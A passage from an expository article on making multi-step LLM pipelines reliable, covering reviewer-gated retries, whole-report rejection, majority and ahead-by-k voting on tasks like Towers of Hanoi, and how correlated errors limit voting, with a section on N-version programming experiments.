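Instead of revising a flagged part, the program can throw it away and ask for a fresh attempt, and keep going until the reviewer accepts one. On each attempt, the worker produces a wrong part that the reviewer accepts with probability p(1 − d), and a right part that the reviewer accepts with probability (1 − p)(1 − f). Any other outcome leads to another attempt. If the attempts are independent, the share of accepted parts that are wrong is

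p' = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

If workers get 5% of parts wrong (p), and the reviewer catches 80% of the wrong parts (d) and mistakenly rejects 10% of the correct ones (f), then 1.16% of accepted parts are wrong and 20.7% of the 20-part reports fail. The program needs about 23 worker calls instead of 20 because rejected parts are redone.

Under these assumptions, retrying improves the parts whenever the reviewer flags wrong parts more often than right ones (d > f), however good the workers are. When the reviewer flags a right part by mistake, the worker tries again. The new attempt is wrong only as often as the worker usually is, and it also has to pass the reviewer, so false alarms add calls but few errors.

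*Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this formula for several checks per attempt. Each check multiplies the odds that an accepted part is wrong by (1 − d)/(1 − f), which is 0.22 in the example. Requiring two checks to accept would reduce the report's failure rate from 20.7% to 5.1%, using about 26 worker calls. This calculation assumes that the checks miss errors independently, which is a strong assumption when the same model runs both.

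Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, shows that for a given task and reviewer, extra attempts make it more likely that the reviewer accepts an answer, but don't change the chance that an accepted answer is right. That chance also depends heavily on the worker. *Verification-Gated Redraw and Repair for Local Small Language Models* (2026) had two small models retry programming tasks until their code passed a set of public tests, then graded the code with a separate set. For one model, 25 of 69 accepted programs were wrong, and for the other, 11 of 62 (18%) were. The public tests caught 84% of the second model's wrong programs and rejected no right ones, but more than half of the programs it wrote were wrong. If workers got only 5% of parts wrong, the same tests would leave less than 1% of accepted parts wrong.

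*Auditing the Judge* (2026) gives the error rate among unflagged outputs as p(1 − d)/(1 − s), where s is the share of all outputs that the reviewer flags. Within any one batch, this formula follows from counting outputs, so it holds without assuming independence. Applying it to later retries requires the worker and reviewer to behave the same way on each new attempt.

Suppose instead that the worker is always wrong on 5% of parts and always right on the rest. A retry on one of the hopeless parts produces another wrong answer. The reviewer usually catches it, the program asks again, and after five attempts on average the reviewer misses one and the program accepts it. With no limit on retries, every hopeless part ends up in the report, and 64.2% of reports fail, exactly as if there were no reviewer. (If the reviewer catches that particular mistake every time, the program never stops retrying.)

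Real workers fall between these extremes. According to Iyengar, Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves problems from a set of competition maths 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts would include a right answer 96% of the time. The actual figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), which drew 10,000 attempts per problem, also found many problems with only rare right answers. Zhao and colleagues report that error rates varied sharply between the steps of their tasks, so a single average rate did not describe repeated attempts well.

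The number of attempts is therefore a useful warning sign that an accepted part may be wrong. In the example with hopeless parts and a 10% false alarm rate, 1.2% of the parts accepted at the first attempt are wrong, compared with 8.6% at the second and 43% at the third. If the program stops after three rejections and marks the part as unresolved, it holds back about half of the hopeless parts and only one right part in a thousand. A person or a different model can then take over the unresolved parts.

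### Repairing parts or rejecting the whole report

A more cautious-looking policy is to reject the entire report if the reviewer flags any part of it. Assume again that d = 80% and there are no false alarms. A part escapes a flag with probability 1 − pd = 96%, so all 20 escape with probability 0.96<sup>20</sup> = 44.2%, and the program rejects the other 55.8% of reports. The released reports include all the fully right ones, which make up 0.95<sup>20</sup> = 35.8% of the total. The rest of the released reports are wrong:

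P(released and wrong) = (1 − pd)<sup>n</sup> − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 8.4%

The program releases a wrong report in 8.4% of all cases, compared with an 18.2% failure rate under part-by-part repair. But it releases only 44.2% of the reports, and 8.4/44.2 ≈ 19% of those are wrong.

| Policy | Reports released | Share of released reports that are wrong | Right reports per 100 started |
|---|---|---|---|
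| No review | 100% | 64.2% | 35.8 |
| Reject the whole report, no false alarms | 44.2% | 18.9% | 35.8 |
| Reject the whole report, 10% false alarms | 5.5% | 20.7% | 4.4 |
| Repair flagged parts perfectly, no false alarms | 100% | 18.2% | 81.8 |

Rejecting a wrong report doesn't correct it, so rejections can't increase the number of right reports. False alarms cut that number sharply, because a fully right report has to pass 20 checks without a false alarm. When the false alarm rate per check is f = 10%, only 12% of fully right reports pass.

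If attempts are independent, redoing the whole report after each rejection until it passes gives the same final error rate as redoing only the flagged parts, but it takes many more worker calls. Without false alarms, redoing the whole report takes about 45 calls on average, compared with 21 for redoing only the flagged parts. With 10% false alarms, it takes about 364, compared with 23.

Whole-report rejection makes more sense when nobody can make repairs and a missing report is much less harmful than a wrong one. It may also be the only option if the check can't locate the error, as when a test shows that a program is broken but not which file is to blame. Even then, the program can check smaller groups of parts. Suppose a perfect check costs c worker calls whatever the size of the group, and the program redoes any group of k parts that fails. Each attempt at a group costs k + c and succeeds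 with probability (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>, so the total expected cost is

(n/k)(k + c)(1 − p)<sup>−k</sup>

For 20 parts at p = 5% and c = 1, checking every part separately takes the equivalent of 42 worker calls, checking the whole report at once takes 59, and checking in groups of four takes 31. Zhao and colleagues, who derive this formula, show that the best group size is roughly the square root of c/p when c and p are both small. If the work needed for a check grows in proportion to the size of the group, checking each part separately takes the least work overall.

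One experiment tested this with GPT-6 Astra on chains of 16 arithmetic steps, where the model got 4.9% of steps wrong. Without checks, 51 of 100 chains came out right, compared with the 45% predicted by the all-parts formula. On another 100 chains, a program checked the work every four steps and sent the model back to the last good point whenever it found an error. These chains took about 25 model calls each, and 99 came out right. The checking program could compute the right answer by itself, which a reviewer of a company survey can't do.

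## Can several attempts at the same question take the place of a reviewer?

If nobody can look up the right answer to a part, the program can still have several workers vote on it. Nobody has to recognise an error, as long as the right answer gets the most votes.

Suppose the program asks three workers for each part of the 20-part report. Each is wrong 5% of the time, the errors are independent, and (the worst case) wrong answers always agree with each other. The vote goes wrong if at least two of the three workers are wrong. There are three possible pairs, each wrong while the remaining worker is right with probability p²(1 − p), and all three are wrong with probability p³. The error rate per part is then

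3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 0.725%

and 13.5% of reports fail instead of 64.2%. For any odd number m of attempts, the same reasoning gives the binomial formula

P(vote wrong) = Σ C(m, j) p<sup>j</sup>(1 − p)<sup>m−j</sup>, summed over j from (m + 1)/2 to m

Here j is the number of wrong attempts, and C(m, j) is the number of ways to choose which j of the m attempts are wrong. The last column of the table shows the detection rate a reviewer would need to achieve the same result, assuming it correctly repairs every error it detects and raises no false alarms.

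| Attempts per part | Part wrong | 20-part reports that fail | Equivalent detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 64.2% | None |
| 3 | 0.725% | 13.5% | 85.5% |
| 5 | 0.116% | 2.3% | 97.7% |
| 7 | 0.019% | 0.4% | 99.6% |
| 9 | 0.003% | 0.07% | 99.9% |

Under these assumptions, three attempts at each question do slightly better than the reviewer who catches 80% of errors, and they take 60 worker calls in total. Voting also helps workers who are already very accurate, while a reviewer who raises false alarms may not. If workers have a 1% error rate, a vote of three lowers the report's failure rate from 18.2% to 0.6%, whereas the imperfect reviewer in the earlier example raised it to 22.6%.

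When workers are wrong 5% of the time, each pair of extra voters cuts the error rate to about a sixth. For small p, the error rate is about 3p² with three voters, 10p³ with five and 35p⁴ with seven, so it falls exponentially as voters are added. In a large vote, adding two voters multiplies the error rate by about 4p(1 − p). That factor is 0.19 for workers who are wrong 5% of the time but 0.96 for those who are wrong 40% of the time, so weak workers need a very large vote to reach a low error rate.

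### Condorcet's theorem and the 50% condition

The Marquis de Condorcet published the general result in 1785, with juries in mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains that his theorem covers majority votes between two options and makes simple assumptions about the voters' competence and independence. If each voter is right more than half the time, a larger group is more likely to be right and its chance of error shrinks towards zero, but if each is right less than half the time, a larger group is more likely to be wrong. When each voter is wrong 40% of the time, a majority vote among three is wrong 35% of the time, and one among 101 is wrong about 2% of the time. When each voter is wrong 60% of the time, those figures are 65% and 98%.

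When there are two options, an even number of voters has no advantage over the odd number just below it. Liu (2026) proves in *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* that four voters are right exactly as often as three if the program breaks ties at random.

With more than two possible answers, the right one can win without a majority if it is more common than any single wrong one. Anchan and Sen point out that the binomial formula therefore overstates the failure rate for open-ended questions. If five workers attempt a part and no two wrong answers ever match, two right answers are enough to win. The vote then fails at most 0.003% of the time, compared with 0.116% in the table.

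The independence assumption is harder to defend. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012), writing about human voters, describe it as "notoriously violated" and blame it for the conclusion that large crowds are infallible. From premises they consider defensible, they prove only that large groups do better than small ones but are still fallible.

### Stopping when one answer is far enough ahead

A vote of fixed size uses as many attempts on an easy part as on a hard one. In *first-to-ahead-by-k* voting, the program collects attempts until one answer has k more votes than any other. With k = 3, three matching answers are enough to settle a part. If the first three attempts split 2–1, the leading answer is only one vote ahead, so voting continues. If the next two attempts also give that answer, it leads 4–1 and voting stops.

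The chance that the right answer wins has a simple formula if every wrong attempt gives the same wrong answer. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead. If it contains j wrong votes, it contains j + k right ones, so its probability is (1 − p)<sup>j+k</sup>p<sup>j</sup>. Now turn every right vote into a wrong one and every wrong vote into a right one. In this mirror image the wrong answer wins by k, with probability p<sup>j+k</sup>(1 − p)<sup>j</sup>. The original sequence is ((1 − p)/p)<sup>k</sup> times as likely as its mirror image, whatever j is. Every way for the right answer to win has such a mirror image, so the odds on the whole race are also ((1 − p)/p)<sup>k</sup> to 1, and

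P(right answer wins) = 1/(1 + (p/(1 − p))<sup>k</sup>)

(Papers on this method usually write p for the chance that an attempt is *right*, which turns the formula into 1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)<sup>k</sup>).)

A single worker with an error rate of p = 5% has odds of 19 to 1 of being right. If attempts continue until one answer leads by k = 3 votes, the odds rise to 19³, or 6,859 to 1. Each attempt adds an average of 1 − 2p = 0.9 votes to the right answer's lead, and the lead almost always ends at 3, so reaching a decision takes only about 3/0.9 = 3.3 attempts.

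For a fair comparison, an ordinary vote should also stop once its result is certain. A best-of-five vote can stop as soon as one answer has three votes.

| Rule | Average attempts per part | Part wrong | 20-part reports that fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| First to 2 votes (best of 3) | 2.1 | 0.725% | 13.5% |
| Ahead by 2 | 2.2 | 0.276% | 5.4% |
| First to 3 votes (best of 5) | 3.2 | 0.116% | 2.3% |
| Ahead by 3 | 3.3 | 0.015% | 0.3% |

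Accepting an answer only when it leads by three votes takes hardly more attempts than accepting the first answer to get three votes, and it leaves about an eighth as many errors. This is because the extra attempts all go to parts on which the workers disagree.

Raising k by one multiplies the odds by another 19, so the report can be about 19 times as long at the same risk. By the union bound, n parts stay within a failure rate of δ if n(p/(1 − p))<sup>k</sup> ≤ δ, which rearranges to

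k ≥ ln(n/δ) / ln((1 − p)/p)

The required k therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of parts. For δ = 5% and workers with a 5% error rate, 20 parts need k = 3 and a million parts need k = 6. But if workers are wrong 40% of the time, a million parts need k = 42, and each race takes about 210 attempts.

### A million steps without an error

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, tried this rule on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves, and the test required every one to be right. In earlier tests by another team, leading models solving the whole puzzle alone were reliable only up to five or six disks.

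The system, MAKER, gives every move to a fresh call of gpt-4.1-mini, a fairly small OpenAI model. The prompt contains the strategy, the previous move and the disks' current position. The worker returns the next move and the resulting position. The program holds a vote on the move and position as a pair, then passes the winning pair to the next worker. Meyerson and colleagues first measured several models' error rates on a random sample of steps, then used the formula to estimate each model's cost for a full run with a 95% chance of success. o3-mini made the fewest errors per step, but gpt-4.1-mini, with k = 3, was by far the cheapest of the proprietary models for a full run.

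MAKER also discards any answer that is longer than 750 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) or in the wrong format, and generates another. Short answers were wrong roughly once in a thousand, but answers beyond about 700 tokens were wrong about once in ten. In one type of discarded answer, the model misread the position early on and then reasoned in circles until it hit the length limit.

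The run finished without a wrong move. At one error per thousand steps, a run without voting would have contained about a thousand errors. Requiring a two-vote lead would have left about one error on average, and requiring a three-vote lead would have left about a one-in-a-thousand chance of any error. Taking the first answer to get three votes would have worked as well in this run.

Not every step fitted the theory. Most took only about three votes, but step 10,241 took 18 rounds. In the sample wrong answers that Meyerson and colleagues print, the worker read the tallest stack upside down, mistook disk 14 at the bottom for the top disk, and moved disk 13 onto it. Two versions of this mistake competed with the right answer. They had the same wrong move, but the resulting position was recorded differently, so the program counted them as different answers. That split probably helped the right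 answer, but its lead kept growing when the team drew more samples afterwards.

Meyerson and colleagues also counted the steps on which both of the first two votes were wrong. They would have expected one or two at most if all steps had been equally hard and the errors independent. They found many more when they allowed long answers and used a parser (the code that extracts the move) that repaired bad formatting. Discarding suspicious answers removed some of this excess but barely changed the average error rate.

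An earlier check had missed the problem. It compared two runs over the same 10,000 random steps and found no step that was wrong both times. But at one error per thousand steps, each run contains only about ten wrong steps. Even if a second attempt at each of those ten had a 5% chance of being wrong, 50 times the usual rate, the check would find no repeated error about 60% of the time.

### Why the puzzle suited voting

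Meyerson and colleagues told the worker in every prompt to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move had not involved it, and otherwise to make the only legal move that does not move it. They supplied this plan because they wanted to test whether models can carry out a plan, rather than whether they can devise one. They acknowledge that an ordinary program can also solve the puzzle.

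The steps were also tiny, which affects the vote as well as the error rate. A worker that makes 50 decisions in a row, with a 5% chance of error on each, gets them all right only 8% of the time, so the program would need many attempts before several correct ones matched. Under Meyerson and colleagues' formulas, the computation needed for a reliable result grows exponentially with the number of steps per worker.

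Finally, the program could compare answers exactly. Two good accounts of a company's finances will differ in wording and content, so a program that requires exact matches would find no majority. Meyerson and colleagues also tested a version that does its own planning, on multiplication of large numbers. Some workers proposed ways to split the problem, and others voted on them. Voting brought the system to a perfect score on five-digit numbers and about 95% on six-digit ones, but those answers are also easy to compare.

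The approach showed its limits on a harder puzzle. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) used the same ahead-by-3 vote on Checkers Jumping, in which two blocks of N pieces on a row must swap places. The model was again given the strategy, and each move was a separate call, this time to o4-mini.

| Pieces per block | Moves needed | Solved with one attempt per move | Solved with ahead-by-3 voting |
|---|---|---|---|
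| 11 | 143 | 14% | 76% |
| 12 | 168 | 0% | 16% |
| 13 | 195 | 0% | 0% |

These tasks have fewer than 200 moves, so length can't explain the failures. On Towers of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, o4-mini's error rate was at most 8% on every step. On Checkers Jumping, it was close to zero on most steps but above 50% on a few once the blocks had 12 pieces. On those steps the wrong answer usually wins the vote, and adding votes makes it more likely to win. The average error rate can therefore be low even when Condorcet's condition fails on the one step that decides the run.

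Pushkin and Abbé left out MAKER's rule for discarding suspicious answers, so they didn't test the full system. They doubt the rule would help where a model is confidently wrong. Their own remedy is to have workers predict eight moves ahead whenever simple attempts disagree, then take a vote among predictions that started from neighbouring positions. This raised o4-mini's success rate to 56% with 12 pieces per block and 76% with 13.

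### Do different random seeds make errors independent?

In *The Six Sigma Agent*, Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026) make the boldest claim for voting in everyday business work, such as checking invoices, routing support tickets and analysing contracts. Their system splits a job into small actions and sends each to five cheap workers. It groups the answers by meaning and picks one from the largest group. If the vote is contested, it asks for up to 13 attempts. They report that five attempts cut a 5% error rate to 0.11%, and the extra attempts cut it to 3.4 errors per million, the manufacturing standard known as Six Sigma.

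These error rates are calculations, though the paper lists them as experimental results. According to an appendix, they come from the binomial formula, which assumes that the attempts are independent. Some of them don't match the formula. For workers with a 5% error rate, the formula gives about 33 errors per million with nine attempts and one per million with 13, but the paper gives 80 and 3.4. Supporting a rate of 3.4 per million by measurement would require checking about 880,000 actions and finding no errors.

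The first five attempts also limit how much extra attempts can help. If the system asks for more only after a 3–2 split, the paper's example of a contested vote, it accepts wrong answers that win 4–1 or 5–0. By the same binomial calculation, that happens about 30 times per million actions, so the system can't reach 3.4 per million even if every error is independent.

Patel and colleagues argue that attempts are independent because their random seeds and temperatures differ (temperature controls how random a model's choices are). But a new seed just gives another draw from the same model and prompt, with the same chance of being wrong on that question. The attempts are therefore independent *given the question*, as Liu's model assumes, but that doesn't justify using an average error rate in the binomial formula. Suppose workers are wrong half the time on a hard tenth of the parts and never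 wrong on the rest. Their average error rate is 5%, but a vote of any odd size is still wrong on half of the hard parts, or 5% overall. Liu shows that, in general, a very large vote gets right only the questions that a single attempt gets right more than half the time, plus half of those it gets right exactly half the time.

Some of Patel and colleagues' figures contradict the assumption. The correlation between errors is 0 when errors are independent and 1 when workers always fail together. They put it at 0.42 for repeated attempts by one model. A higher temperature lowered it to 0.18, and using different model families lowered it to about 0.08. Their formula for correlated errors adds the correlation times p to the error rate. At a correlation of 0.08, this gives about 4,000 errors per million rather than 3.4, and 7.7% of 20-part reports would fail. They nevertheless conclude that the system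 could tolerate a correlation of 0.99, apparently because their formula for the limit gives one minus the right value. With 13 attempts, the highest correlation compatible with 3.4 errors per million is about 0.00005.

Patel and colleagues report that about 11% of actions had contested votes and needed extra attempts. Five independent workers, each with a 5% error rate, would split 3–2 on only 2.3% of actions. Either the workers were wrong more than 5% of the time, or their errors were concentrated in hard actions.

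Repeated attempts sometimes hardly differ. In *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026), language models predicted how individual voters would vote. Claude gave the same prediction in all five runs for more than 99% of the voters, and five runs had no detectable advantage over one for the group of voters the model represented worst.

For yes/no questions, Liu estimates in advance how much a vote could help by asking each question twice and counting how often exactly one answer is right. A vote of three can change accuracy by at most half that rate. For Qwen2.5-7B at a low temperature, the two answers differed on about 0.6% of questions, so a vote of three could gain at most 0.3 percentage points. More randomness can leave more errors for a vote to correct, but it also makes each attempt less accurate. When Liu raised the temperature of Llama 3.1-8B from 0.2 to 2.0, the gain from a vote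 of five rose from zero to 2.6 points, while the accuracy of a single attempt fell.

### When the right answer loses the vote

Voting works only if the right answer is the most common one, whereas a reviewer who can recognise a right answer needs it to appear only once. Nitarach (2026), in *Model Capability Dominates*, tested voting on 50 olympiad-level maths problems in a competition with a five-hour limit. With eight attempts per problem, the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b averaged 39.3 right answers over 21 runs, with a best of 42. The organisers found that when the same model made 20 attempts per problem, at least one was right on about 45.5 of the 50. Nitarach attributes the gap to wrong answers outvoting right ones and suggests using a checker to recover the right ones, but did not test one. Part of the gap must come from comparing eight attempts with 20.

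Extra attempts can reduce the score if they share a fixed amount of time. When Nitarach raised the number of attempts from eight to 32 for the smaller gpt-oss-20b, each attempt had less time. Single-attempt accuracy fell from 61% to 52%, and the vote's score fell from 31 to 26.

For the company survey, the program would also have to decide which answers count as the same. Patel and colleagues' system compares numerical summaries of the answers' meaning and groups answers whose summaries are similar enough. Two sentences that differ only in a revenue figure may well end up in the same group, so the winning group can contain both right and wrong answers. The system then has a language model pick the most correct answer from that group, which makes the model a reviewer with its own miss rate.

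## What changes when workers make the same mistakes?

Suppose three workers research the same company and all find a news article with the wrong revenue figure. Because they agree, the program accepts the figure, and the vote doesn't catch the error. The formulas for votes and the exact formula for all-parts tasks both rely on errors being independent. Shared errors change the two results in opposite directions.

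When every part of a report must be right, errors do less harm if they occur together in one report than if they are spread over many, because one wrong part is enough to make a report fail. But when workers vote on an answer, making errors on the same question does more harm, because a vote corrects a mistake only if most of the workers avoid it.

### How far can dependence move the result?

Some limits hold whatever the dependence. An all-parts task fails at least as often as its worst part, and by the union bound it fails at most as often as the error rates add up to:

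max(p<sub>1</sub>, …, p<sub>n</sub>) ≤ P(failure) ≤ p<sub>1</sub> + … + p<sub>n</sub>

The task's failure rate is at its lower limit if the other parts go wrong only when the worst part does. In the earlier example, where 19 workers each fail 3% of the time and one fails 43% of the time, the task's failure rate could be anywhere from 43% to 100%. It is 68% if the workers fail independently.

Positive dependence keeps the failure rate in the lower part of this range. If knowing that the earlier parts are right never makes the next part less likely to be right, the failure rate for the standard report is at most 64.2%, the figure for independent errors. Only negative dependence can push it higher, for instance if workers share a limited number of searches and one thorough worker leaves too few for another to get its data.

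The limits are different for a majority vote. Three workers who each have a 5% error rate give an average of 15 wrong answers per 100 questions. The vote is wrong only when at least two workers are wrong, so at most 7.5 votes in 100 can be wrong. This maximum is reached if exactly two workers are wrong whenever any worker is. If no two workers are ever wrong on the same question, the vote is never wrong. For any odd number m of voters with error rate p, the upper limit is 2mp/(m + 1). This is below 2p, so a vote can at worst nearly double the error rate of a single worker.

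### One draw copied by every worker

These ranges are wide, and narrowing them requires a model of how the workers' errors depend on one another. The simplest is the *common-shock model*, which Anchan and Sen use as their worked example. With probability ρ, a single draw applies to all the workers, making them all wrong with probability p and all right otherwise. With probability 1 − ρ, each worker gets its own independent draw. In both cases, any given worker is wrong with probability p.

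Two workers are both wrong with probability ρp + (1 − ρ)p², which is ρp(1 − p) higher than the p² expected if their errors were independent. The correlation between any two workers' errors is this excess divided by p(1 − p), the excess when two workers always fail together, so the correlation equals ρ. At p = 5% and ρ = 0.3, when one worker is wrong, another is wrong 33.5% of the time, compared with 5% if their errors were independent.

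For the unchecked report, with one shock covering all 20 workers,

P(failure) = ρp + (1 − ρ)(1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>)

which is 1.5% + 0.7 × 64.2% = 46.4%. The average is still one wrong part per report. But 1.5% of reports are now wrong in all 20 parts, which would practically never happen with independent errors.

Suppose each part gets three attempts and a vote, and shocks occur independently in each part. A part then goes wrong with probability 1.5% + 0.7 × 0.725% = 2.01%, and the report fails 33.3% of the time instead of 13.5%.

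| Correlation (ρ) | One worker per part, shock across the report | Three votes per part, shock within each part | Unlimited votes per part, shock within each part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64.2% | 13.5% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 58.2% | 20.7% | 9.5% |
| 0.3 | 46.4% | 33.3% | 26.1% |
| 0.5 | 34.6% | 44.1% | 39.7% |
| 1 | 5% | 64.2% | 64.2% |

The effect of a shared cause depends as much on which workers it affects as on how strong it is. If the shock at ρ = 0.3 affected all 60 workers at once instead of each part separately, the report with three votes per part would fail only 11.0% of the time, less often than with independent errors. A bad source about one company makes the three workers on that company fail together, so voting can't correct the error. Voting can't correct a flaw that affects all companies equally either, but the resulting errors are concentrated in a few reports.

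A shared cause of errors is still undesirable. The comparison holds each worker's error rate at 5%, so shared errors replace independent ones. In practice, a confusing instruction usually adds to the errors workers would make anyway. If it adds a 5% chance that all the parts go wrong together, the unchecked report fails 65.9% of the time, not 46.4%.

The last column of the table shows the *voting floor*. Adding voters shrinks the error from independent mistakes towards zero but doesn't reduce the error from copied ones, so the error rate per part can't fall below ρp. At ρ = 0.3, the floor is 1.5%. Going from one attempt per part to three lowers the report's failure rate from 64.2% to 33.3%, and going to five lowers it to 27.3%. All further attempts together lower it by only about one more percentage point. Even a perfect selector, which picks a right attempt whenever there is one, can't get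 below the floor, because a copied wrong answer leaves no right attempt to pick.

Anchan and Sen use the floor on voting's error rate to decide between voting over many attempts and making one long attempt. Longer thinking also stops helping at some point, so with a large enough budget, the better method is the one whose error rate levels off at a lower value.

### How many independent voters is a correlated vote worth?

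A popular way to summarise correlation is the *effective number of voters*. It comes from asking how much the share of wrong votes varies from one question to another. With n independent voters, the variance of that share is p(1 − p)/n. If every pair of voters has correlation ρ, the pairs add to the variance, and it becomes

p(1 − p)(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n

Setting this equal to the variance for some number of independent voters gives

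n<sub>eff</sub> = n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

When the correlation between voters' errors is ρ = 0.3, three voters count as 1.9 independent voters, 20 count as 3.0, and no number of voters counts as more than 1/ρ = 3.3.

The formula is right for averages of numbers because variance is what matters there. Fortuna and Bertalanič found that 91% of the error in rough estimates was shared. If ρ is 0.91, thirty workers are equivalent to 1.1 independent workers.

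The effective number of voters does not give the chance that a majority is wrong. At ρ = 0.3, a vote with unlimited voters counts as 3.3 voters, but in the common-shock model it is wrong 1.5% of the time, about twice as often as three independent voters. A vote's accuracy depends on how the errors come to be correlated, as well as on how strongly. Ladha worked out Condorcet's jury theorem for correlated votes in 1992.

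### When some questions are harder than others

Workers' errors can be correlated simply because some questions are harder than others, even if no worker copies another and no source is bad.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed this for programs written by separate programmers. They describe each input by the share of all possible programmers whose program would fail on it. Call this share θ. If two programmers are picked at random, their programs both fail on a given input with probability θ². Averaged over all inputs,

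P(both wrong) = p² + Var(θ)

where p is the average of θ and Var(θ) is its variance. Suppose workers are wrong 10% of the time on half of the questions and never wrong on the other half. Their average error rate is 5%, but two workers are both wrong on 0.5% of questions, twice as often as independent errors would give.

Errors are independent only if every question is equally hard, however low the error rate is. Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with programs that fail on two inputs in 10,000 on average. If their errors were independent, a vote among five such programs would fail on less than one input in a billion. With the varying difficulty in the example, it would take 17 programs to reach that rate. Eckhardt and Lee made up the distribution of difficulty because nobody had measured one.

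This description fits repeated attempts by one language model well. Varying difficulty may explain why Meyerson and colleagues found more repeated errors than expected in their puzzle.

The correlation between errors is now Var(θ)/(p(1 − p)). Many different patterns of difficulty share the same correlation, and votes do very differently on them. In each row below, a single worker is wrong 5% of the time and the correlation is 0.3:

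| Source of the correlation | Vote of 3 wrong | Vote of 101 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Common shock | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| Workers are wrong 33.5% of the time on 14.9% of questions and never on the rest | 3.9% | Under 0.01% |
| Workers are wrong 60% of the time on 4.5% of questions and 2.4% of the time on the rest | 3.1% | 4.4% |

In the middle row, a small vote does worst, but a large vote corrects nearly all the errors because most workers are right even on the hard questions. In the bottom row, voting helps at first, but adding more voters then makes the results worse. This is because a small vote sometimes gets a hard question right by chance, while a large vote almost always gets it wrong and can hardly improve the results on the easy questions.

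Eckhardt and Lee give an example of the same kind in which seven versions were best and further versions raised the failure rate, though it stayed below that of a single program. They also construct cases in which a large vote ends up worse than one program, even though programs fail far less than half the time on average. They prove that a vote beats a single program on average as long as no input defeats more than half of the programmers. (A weaker condition also suffices, provided that inputs just above one half are balanced by enough inputs just below it.)

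What can someone conclude who has measured only an error rate and a correlation? Anchan and Sen derive a range for the error rate of an unlimited vote:

0 ≤ floor ≤ ρp(1 − p)/(ρp(1 − p) + (½ − p)²)

At p = 5% and ρ = 0.3, the range runs from 0 to 6.6%. The upper end exceeds a single worker's error rate, so these two measurements aren't enough to show that a very large vote would help. A lower correlation narrows the range. Anchan and Sen consider a step with a 5.5% error rate and a correlation of 0.12, close to what they saw in a pilot with repeated samples from the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b. The common-shock floor is then 0.7%, and the highest possible floor is 3.1%.

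### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

Eckhardt and Lee's work is part of a debate about *N-version programming*. In this method, several programmers write the same program from one specification, all the versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority output. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) traces the idea to 1978. The method was expensive, so it was mostly of interest for systems such as aircraft controls and nuclear reactors. Its expected benefit depended on the assumption that separately written versions would fail independently.

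In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They gave students at two American universities a specification for a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They told the students not to discuss the project, and 27 students each produced a program. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random test cases, so that a shared set wouldn't remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran the programs on one million new cases and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests.

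Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases. Knight and Leveson's test statistic implies that independent failures would have produced about 126 such cases. Eight programs failed together on two of the cases.

The overlap also occurred between programs from different universities, so similar teaching doesn't explain it. One program from Virginia failed 2,297 times and one from California failed 936 times. Their failures coincided 325 times, compared with about twice if they had been independent.

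Some of the shared faults were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact mathematics but not with a computer's limited precision. Others checked whether three points lie on a line by testing for an angle of zero and forgot that 180 degrees also counts. Knight and Leveson attribute these faults to the programmers' lack of understanding of numerical analysis and geometry rather than to an unclear specification.

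However, programs that share a fault don't always fail on the same cases, and only the overlap in their failures matters for a vote. The cosine fault caused between 71 and 206 failures in each of the four programs, but it made more than one of them fail on the same case only eight times. With the angle fault, one program failed 231 times and another 37 times, and the first program also failed on all 37 of those cases.

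The published counts are enough to work out how much shared failures would have hurt a majority vote among three programs picked at random. A single program failed on about 700 cases per million on average. In a random group of three, at least two would have failed together on about 37 cases per million, compared with about one per million if failures had been independent. Voting would therefore have cut failures by a factor of about 19, which is a large improvement but far less than the factor of more than 600 expected with independent failures. With all 27 programs voting, the majority would have been right on every case, because no more than eight ever failed together.

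Knight and Leveson likewise caution that their result may not extend to other applications. They say it doesn't mean that N-version programming never works, only that it may be less reliable than it would be if versions failed independently. Supporters of the method still attacked the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of making inaccurate statements about it. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue more generally that no experiment can justify assuming independent failures at the extreme reliability that life-critical systems need.

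About half of the faults in the 1986 experiment involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder, so different people make mistakes there. They also suggest that debugging and testing may remove individual mistakes but leave common misconceptions. If so, making each version more reliable could also make the versions fail in more similar ways. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* models this trade-off between reliability and diversity.

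One remedy is to make the versions differently on purpose. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended Eckhardt and Lee's model to versions developed by different methods and showed that this lowers the chance that several fail at once. The algebra is close to the earlier formula. If two methods have error rates θ<sub>A</sub> and θ<sub>B</sub> on a given input, then

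P(both wrong) = p<sub>A</sub>p<sub>B</sub> + Cov(θ<sub>A</sub>, θ<sub>B</sub>)

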